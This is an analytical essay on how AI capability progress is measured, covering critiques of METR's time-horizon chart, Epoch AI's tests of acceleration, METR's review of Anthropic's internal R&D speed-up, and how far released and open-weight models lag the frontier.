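On November 20, METR published a larger revision by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It covers public models and the abilities that matter for automating AI research, whereas METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from two weeks earlier, was an investigation inside one company.

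The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and more open-ended ones. It also introduces an index, MCI, alongside the time horizon. An index like the ECI can cover very hard tasks without anyone timing a person on them, but its scores aren't in minutes and hours, the everyday units that made METR's chart so easy to understand.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially on the new tasks. It says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months, and four is the revised figure for models since 2023. The continued growth matters because, after Mythos Preview, nobody could tell from METR's chart whether models were still improving at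 the same rate or only clustering near the limit of what the old tasks could measure.

Progress is less clear on tasks that call for judgement. In one, METR's researchers scored new tests of AI ability that models had designed. A year earlier, the designs had been "clearly below the bar". Newer models such as Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar", which is a large improvement but still barely good enough. Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. That is hard to reconcile with the grade, and METR's own wording is the better guide.

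In another task, models scored philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. No automatic test can show whether an argument is good, so someone has to decide what a good score would be. Training is also harder without such a test. Developers have made models much better at coding and maths by rewarding solutions that pass an automatic check, but no such check exists for choosing a promising research question, and the results of that choice may take months to arrive. Judgement has therefore probably improved more slowly than coding.

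But these tasks don't show how much slower progress has been, because a change in grade from "clearly below" to "borderline above" a bar can't be converted into hours or a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI evaluations, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

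### Unrealistic tasks and few human timings

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, and that it is hard to say what it does show. His first complaint is that the tasks are contrived, and he quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended problems or value judgements. The model never has to cooperate or compete with anyone and rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences.

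METR accepts all of this. It calls its tasks "cleaner" than real economic work. In the original study, it found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it later found that they performed substantially worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. METR therefore says that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't do eight hours of a professional's normal work.

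Witkin is right about the level of the chart, and METR doesn't really disagree. Whether he is also right to doubt the trend depends on how fast models are improving at messy work. If models do half as well on messy work but improve at the same rate, the doubling time doesn't change. But if developers train specifically for coding tests with automatic scores, models could be improving more slowly at messy work, and the chart would exaggerate the general pace. The November update is the first step towards finding out, but its judgement tasks cover too little time to settle this. Records of real assignments, such as those in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, test the level more directly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses them to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading.

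Witkin also objects that METR timed the tasks using an exceedingly small and biased sample of its peers. METR replies that it uses skilled professionals in the relevant fields, most of whom went to one of the world's top 100 universities. That addresses the concern about competence but confirms that they were an unusual group. The sample was also small, with about four attempts per task, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

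These weaknesses matter much more for the horizons than for the doubling time. Suppose METR's contractors took twice as long as the people it should have tested. Every task would then look twice as long as it should, and every model's horizon, from GPT-2's to Mythos Preview's, would be double what it should be. The line on the chart would move up, but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, would stay the same.

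ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data, treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR also timed only successful attempts, and people who gave up would presumably have needed longer. Accounting for them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

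The doubling time is more vulnerable to an error that affects only long tasks, since recent models' horizons depend most on those. Suppose the estimates of human time for long tasks are twice too high, so that Opus 4.5's true horizon is 160 minutes instead of 320, while GPT-4's figure is correct. The doubling time between the two models then rises from 151 days to 179. That difference is real, but it is less than a fifth, because the twofold error removes only one of the six and a half doublings between the models.

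ErnestScribbler points out that stronger people may have done the harder tasks, a bias of this kind that METR's public data can't rule out. They would finish sooner, so long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the chart would understate recent progress. Witkin's objection could therefore mean that the chart either overstates or understates progress. Philip Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, notes that one of the chart's makers has answered the methodological criticism and believes the central findings withstand it. The reanalyses support that belief for the exponential trend in this kind of task, but they don't justify treating a particular horizon as accurate to within an hour or two.

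### Is success half the time worth anything?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the chart covers only software. A commenter on the post notes that this rate may be extremely valuable to a programmer who checks everything an agent produces and keeps only the successes, but that a company sending the output straight to customers needs something between 95% and 99.9%.

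METR also publishes 80% horizons, which have risen at a similar rate. It does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects the trend at higher success rates to be similar.

That expectation is reasonable if the slope of the curve stays about the same from one model to the next. The 50% and 80% horizons then stay the same number of doublings apart and grow at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian found some evidence for a constant slope. Using one slope for all models predicted unseen results better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. But they fitted the curves mostly to tasks where models sometimes fail, and nobody has checked the curves at a 99% success rate.

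Marcus's point matters much more for what a model can do now. With GPT-5's slope, a task has to be about 280 times shorter than the model's 50% horizon for the model to complete it 99% of the time. GPT-5's 50% horizon was over two hours, so its 99% horizon was about half a minute. If horizons double every 131 days, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about eight doublings, or almost three years, after the 50% horizon does. The 80% horizon takes a little over ten months to catch up. So when a model makes news by reaching a task length at 50%, models may still be a long way from handling tasks of that length reliably enough for work that no one checks, even if the pace never slows.

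METR answers the second objection, about software, by saying it has looked at other fields and found similar exponential trends at different levels. It expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a 12-hour horizon in programming could have a horizon of a few minutes in another field. If other fields improve at the same rate as software, a field with a horizon ten times shorter is about 14 months behind software, and one with a horizon a hundred times shorter is nearly two and a half years behind. A lawyer or a nurse can't tell from the METR chart which of these applies to them, and the assumption of an equal pace is still untested for work that can't be scored automatically.

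## Is improvement speeding up?

METR's doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four, which sounds like proof that AI progress is accelerating. But models can improve very quickly without improving any faster than they did before, and the scale of a chart can make one look like the other. Here are five time horizons from METR, in the rounded form that the newsletter Understanding AI gives, with release dates added:

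| Model | Release | Time horizon | Gain over previous row | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Mar 2022 | 30 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 121 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 40 minutes | 36 minutes | 194 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes | 107 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12 hours | 9 hours | 91 |

Each gain, measured in hours, is far bigger than the one before, as it would be for anything that keeps doubling at a constant rate. METR's chart therefore uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling takes up the same height. A constant doubling time gives a straight line, and progress is accelerating only if the line gets steeper.

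By that standard, the horizon grew more slowly between GPT-4 and o1 than it had before, and then almost twice as fast. The last two rates are too close to rank. METR's revised estimate for GPT-5, which is closer to three and a half hours than three, reverses their order and gives doubling times of 97 and 103 days.

The ECI already works like a logarithmic scale, so a steady 14 points a year is fast progress but not accelerating progress.

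A total can also grow faster each year while each of its parts grows at a steady rate. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate so far in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. If one company starts with 10% of the revenue and grows tenfold a year while the rest grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. The record line for AI models can steepen in the same way when a developer that was already improving faster takes the lead.

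### Eight curves and four measures

In the earlier of its two analyses of whether the pace had changed, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. METR's time horizons showed a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

Epoch AI published a much fuller test, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, on April 16, 2026. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that combines several maths benchmarks, and a similar index for WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score, t is the time in years, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data.

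| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each kind of model | A jump, then a new constant pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, with at most one bend | The pace changes once at most |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
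| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

A flexible curve can follow past data more closely than a straight line even when its extra bends reflect noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and compared the predictions with later scores. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison until the data ran out. Before starting, it chose the average error over the six months after each cutoff as its main measure.

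Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023, and the best predictor was the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models had. The two ECI lines, which rise 6 and 14 points a year, fit that range, since 14 is about 2.3 times 6.

Two straight lines mean that the pace changed once, in late 2024, and has been steady since, while a quadratic or exponential curve would mean that it is still rising. Epoch AI could not rule out a continuing rise, because several of the accelerating curves also did well on each measure. To test the ranking, it left out one data point at a time (or a tenth of the days, when it used daily data) and checked whether another curve came first. There are so few record-setting models that one or two of them are often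 enough to change which curve ranks first.

The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI put it on the list in 2026, knowing when reasoning models had arrived. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have fitted a trend line to models that did not yet exist. The split describes what happened well, but its success as a predictor is less impressive than it looks.

It is also uncertain whether reasoning caused the change. Over the same few months, developers began using much more computing power for each answer and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good solutions. Epoch AI says it cannot cleanly separate the effects of these changes.

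Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because developers have not trained models for the benchmark's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change of pace.

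The other three measures mostly cover maths and programming, which developers have deliberately targeted and where software can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check. The measures also overlap, because the ECI leans towards maths and reasoning and closely tracks METR's horizons. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

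Epoch AI also had to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. Suppose a developer's research advances by a steady 14 points a year. If it releases a model every six months, its best public model is on average 3.5 points behind its research. If it releases one every month, the average gap is only 0.6 points. Switching from half-yearly to monthly releases therefore raises the average public score by about three points, even though the research is no faster.

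To avoid this, Epoch AI joined successive records with straight lines, as if the best model had improved a little every day between releases. It also repeated the test using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and again after preparing the data in two other ways. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Epoch AI could test only models that outsiders could use, but METR got a much closer look at one developer, Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's staff worked with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR published the results on November 5.

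The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which also covers models that the company has not released. METR fitted separate trend lines to the scores before and after October 2025, and the later line is 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's benchmark progress in the past year appears to match its progress in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

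The confidence interval is too narrow. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

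After also considering other evidence, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Some on the team disagreed. The finding surprised many people who follow the field closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

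Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing parts include estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for later models and details of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

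That is a plausible reason, and METR did tell readers where the cuts affected its conclusions. Still, anyone who believes the twofold figure is mostly trusting METR. Bot Mutiny notes two possible pressures on METR's judgement. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticises redactions.

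Even if everything were published, the AECI would still measure only tasks with checkable answers. METR lists this as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. But METR also notes that AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact, in the summary that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes differences between its newest models harder to measure.

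### A jump, a steeper line or a company catching up?

Progress can double in a year because the pace has doubled or because of a single jump. Suppose that Anthropic's models used to gain 12 points a year and have gained 24 in the past year. They might have improved steadily at the new rate, or at the old rate with a single jump of 12 points. The two explanations differ only in what they predict next. Over the following six months, the models would gain 6 points at the old rate and 12 at the new one.

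The obvious candidate for a jump is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a step at Mythos and no other change of pace, but he argues that Anthropic's newer internal models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports. If Mythos had been a single jump, later models should have lowered the estimate.

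The measured acceleration also depends on which models are compared, and it fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also thinks that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

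Epoch AI's scores for public models allow a rough check. In the table below, the scores up to September 2025 come from its earlier analysis. It gave the scores for Fable 5 (162.5) and Fable 5.2 (174) in September and November 2026.

| Models compared | Points gained | Days | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's best** | | | |
| Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5 | 19.9 | 578 | 12.5 |
| Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 | 16.1 | 253 | 23 |
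| Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 11.5 | 153 | 27 |
| **Best of any developer** | | | |
| Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5 | 23.4 | 525 | 16 |
| GPT-5 to Fable 5 | 12.5 | 306 | 15 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 | 11.5 | 153 | 27 |

Anthropic's public models show about the same acceleration that METR found. From Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.2, they gained about 25 points a year, twice the earlier rate. But the best public model from any developer improved no faster between GPT-5 and Fable 5 than in the year and a half before GPT-5. Until June 2026, a customer who always used the best public model would have seen fast progress but no acceleration beyond the one that came with reasoning models.

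Anthropic's acceleration came partly from catching up with the leader. Claude 3 Opus set a record in February 2024, but by September 2025 Anthropic's best model was 3.6 points behind GPT-5. By June 2026 it was in the lead again, or very close to it. Anthropic gained 16 points in that time, about 7 more than it would have at its old pace, and closing the gap accounts for about half of those 7. If Anthropic had kept up with the field in the earlier period, its later pace of 25 points a year would be about 1.5 times its earlier pace instead of twice.

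Catching up cannot explain Anthropic's progress since June, because Anthropic was already in the lead. Its gain of 11.5 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 is more than twice what its old pace would have produced in five months. This gain is evidence against a single jump at Mythos, and it does not depend on internal models. But it is very recent, and about 8 of the 11.5 points came with Fable 5.2 alone, so it could be a second jump. It will take several more releases to tell whether progress is coming in frequent jumps or at a faster steady pace.

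These figures are rough because the scores come from different versions of the index and one early model's score is highly uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for that model, Claude 3 Opus, runs from 118 to 131, which would put Anthropic's early pace anywhere from 10 to 18 points a year and its acceleration at a factor of 1.4 to 2.5. METR's estimate has the same kind of uncertainty about its starting point.

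METR investigated only Anthropic, so its findings do not show whether OpenAI or Google has sped up internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can do AI research by March 2028. That target date does not show how fast OpenAI's models are improving now.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

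METR guesses that AI help with research accounts for a majority of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast without that help. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on the share.

METR is much more confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic certainly uses more compute than it did a year ago, but its compute was also growing when its models were improving more slowly, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up.

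But with revenue growing tenfold a year by Todd's estimate, Anthropic could pay for more researchers, data and computing power for experiments, as well as training compute. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. METR had access to headcount figures and presumably took them into account, but the public cannot see how.

Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, argues that a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. This is a good argument against a single breakthrough, which would produce one jump, but a weaker one against hiring, because a company that keeps expanding its staff faster than before can keep benefiting.

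The timing also fits poorly with AI being the only cause. The steeper trend begins in October 2025, when Anthropic's best public model was Sonnet 4.5. METR thinks that other causes played a large role at that stage and that AI's contribution grew later. If so, the pace stayed at about double throughout only if the other causes faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew. Otherwise the pace kept rising during the year, and the estimate of 1.9 is an average that understates the rate at the end. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently increased further.

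One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. AI still mostly assists researchers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

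Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. The company adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what eight times as much code would imply for research. Its calculation assumes that each line is as good as before and no wordier. All the standard economic models in the note then predict that researchers get more than twice as much done. In a Cobb-Douglas model, for example, output depends on code and other work as

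output = code^β × other work^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If they spent half their time on coding and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much output. But the result depends heavily on the quality of the code. If half of it is padding, the useful amount has risen only fourfold and output doubles. If three quarters is padding, output rises by only 1.4 times.

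More research output does not speed up model improvement by the same factor either. Experiments have to run on a limited supply of chips, and a quick experiment can still be useless. If researchers' output and computing power mattered equally, and computing power followed its old trend, a 2.8-fold rise in output would make model progress about 1.7 times as fast under the same formula. That is close to METR's estimate, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether equal weights are realistic.

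Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures for themselves. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express reports that this was double what they had said a few months earlier about Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people voted with emoji reactions and probably gave the question little thought. The employees were also judging their own work, which can go 12 times as fast without making training runs any shorter.

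The exact size of the acceleration matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By then the company plans to have stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its own AI development. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, the private text that METR read was less definite, with a central estimate slightly under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

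METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands against its policy. That analysis is unlikely to settle whether the company is above or below 2, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

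## How far behind the best is the model in use?

Some of METR's evidence for faster progress at Anthropic came from unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in 2026, the first in July, the second in August to September and the third in September to October. None of the three had been released when METR published its findings on November 5. This fits claim (c), that something better than the released version already exists. Most people don't use even the best released version. They may use an open-weight, cheaper or old model, and the research they read about AI may describe one that is older still.

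### Models that only the developer can use

Fable 5.2 came out four days after METR's report. METR identified the three models only by codename, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable 5.2 is one of them. If it is Model 4, it was released at most ten weeks after training ended. If it is Model 2, the gap was 14 to 19 weeks. Developers spend part of this time on safety tests, but they also use the model internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, says companies do this with their most advanced models for weeks or months before any public release.

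Three training runs that end within about four months are five or six weeks apart. If a model takes longer than that to reach customers, the next one finishes training before the first goes on sale. The newer model may belong to a smaller, cheaper line and so not be better, but a developer working at this pace will rarely be selling its best model.

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic announced it in early April 2026, but Maheshwari and colleagues write that it had been available inside the company for at least six weeks, which means since late February at the latest. At that point Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model, was about three weeks old. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview and released two weaker models to the public, Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May. The public got a model of the same class as Mythos Preview on June 9, when Anthropic released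 Fable 5, at least 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did.

A head start like this creates a larger gap when progress is faster. At 14 ECI points a year, the slope of Epoch AI's record line, a three-month lead amounts to 3.5 points. At about 25 points a year, the recent pace of Anthropic's public models, it amounts to about 6. Developers can also use their models much more heavily than customers do, an advantage that would remain even if everyone had the same model. Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that the difference in computing power is "like 10,000x".

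For OpenAI and Google there is no list of finished training runs, but the dates on which outside testers got a model give a minimum. If a tester had a model three weeks before its release, the model was at least three weeks old. These are some of the dates collected by miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, who compiled them with the help of an AI model and spot-checked the results:

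| Model | Outside testing under way or in preparation | Release | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | about 7 months |
| GPT-4o | early March 2024 | May 13, 2024 | about 10 weeks |
| o1-preview | September 3, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | July 10, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 22, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | 7 days |
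| Claude Opus 4.6 | January 24, 2026 | February 5, 2026 | 12 days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2, 2026 | April 23, 2026 | 21 days |

The later gaps are short because testers got access late, and the models may have existed long before then. These gaps therefore don't show that developers now release models almost as soon as they have them. Testers also often receive an early version that differs from the one on sale.

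OpenAI publicly demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and released it 117 days later. Fortune (2025) reports that in the demonstration o3 scored just over 25% on the FrontierMath problems, where models such as GPT-4 and Gemini managed less than 2%. Anyone who wrote in January 2025 that AI could hardly do such problems was right only about the models on sale.

Google's gaps are harder to measure. miclchen found only that outside testers had Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" in early 2024. More recently, governments and trusted partners got Gemini 4 Argon about two weeks before developers and subscribers did. Google described a system called AI co-mathematician in May 2026, and Epoch AI lists it as unreleased at the end of that month.

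### Turning a score gap into months

Outsiders can measure the gap between open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers sell access but keep the weights, because both have public scores. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best closed one for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. On average, the open model was four months and 8 ECI points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11) behind.

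The 8-point gap and the four-month lag don't seem to match. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI got four months by instead looking up when the closed models were last at the open model's level.

Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, makes the difference easier to see. It scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5, on November 18, 2025. By look-up, Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind when it came out. Division starts from the score of the current leader, which changed three days later:

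| Date in 2026 | Best closed model | Kimi K2.6 behind by | Lag by division | Lag by look-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 20 | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 6.1 points | 5.3 months | 5.0 months |
| April 23 | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 7.8 points | 6.6 months | 5.1 months |

When GPT-5.5 Pro came out, the lag estimated by division grew by more than a month, while the lag estimated by look-up grew by only three days. The division estimate rises as soon as the best model's score jumps. The look-up estimate counts from a fixed date in the past, so it grows by one day each day until a better open model appears.

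Look-up and division give different results because closed models improve in jumps rather than along a smooth line. Gemini 3 Pro raised the record from about 150 to 153.5 in one day. On a smooth line rising 14 points a year, the record would have passed Kimi's 151.6 about 1.6 months before it reached 153.5. Look-up leaves out those 1.6 months because no closed model on sale scored between the two. Adding them to the 5.1 months from look-up gives 6.7 months, almost the same as the result by division.

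Epoch AI's rule for deciding when a model has caught up lowers its figure further. Epoch AI randomly resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. An open model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these samples, so it can count as level even when it is probably worse. If Kimi K2.6 had caught up with Gemini 3 Pro by this rule, but with no later model, its lag would be counted from December 11, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, and would shrink from 5.0 months to 4.3 at release. Without this allowance, Epoch AI's average lag is six months instead of four. The allowance therefore accounts for about two of the three months between the two methods, and the jumps account for most of the rest.

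Four months is a cautious estimate because it counts only a statistically clear lead. Six months is a better guess at how long ago closed models were at the same level. Neither figure measures how much a user would gain by switching today. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) distinguishes the gap at a given level of capability from the distance to the absolute frontier. In June, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-5.4 had scored about the same 3.4 months earlier, but by June Fable 5 was at 60.

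### Is the open-weight lag shrinking?

Raschka's more recent figures are similar. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, explains that he scores every model on one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index, so changes to the index can't distort the comparison. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, came out in early November with the same score as Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. By then Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 368, compared with Kimi's 337.

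The lag at release has gone up and down without a clear trend. In Raschka's data, it was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI had earlier found an average gap of three months and about 7 points from January 2023 to October 2025, slightly smaller than the gap in early 2026.

Some people have nevertheless expected the gap to close soon. In *Prediction*, Dborin named December 3, 2026 as the day a frontier open-weight model would be released. On that day, Raschka put the lag at three months. He also found that the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months, which was a better guide.

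Figures from Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, point to a similar convergence. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons and found open models 4.4 months behind, with their time horizons doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But METR's own estimate of the doubling time for the leading models since 2023 is 4.3 months (131 days), and at that rate open models would catch up much more slowly. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, has described its report as partly advocacy.

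The lag also depends on the test. GLM-5.2 came out in mid-June 2026, and several groups, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), matched it to older closed models. AISI did so in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which also tested DeepSeek V4-Pro.

| Source | What it compared | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
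|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | Several | 4 to 7 months |

One model can thus be three months behind or six. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall. In October, however, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, longer than its general average of four. The evidence does not settle whether open models are especially weak in cybersecurity. By AISI's measurements, at least, their lag in that field had become shorter than the 6 to 10 months seen for most of 2025.

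The shorter estimates may be too short. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers train harder for the public tests. The comparison also omits some of the best closed models because their developers haven't released them. In July, thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four and probably six months behind, partly because Moonshot had reported all its benchmark results at maximum effort. He added that the lag was shorter than before, "but the months are denser now". If closed models gain 25 points a year instead of 14, a four-month lag means a gap of 8 points instead of 5.

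Anyone who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of 64 or more AI chips for it. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of the chart, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own small machine is therefore much further behind than the usual four months. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card reach the level of the frontier within a year.

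### Which models do people run?

The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) wrote in August, in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, that 84% of tokens on OpenRouter "aren't state of the art". OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models. The figure is real, but it covers less than the quotation suggests.

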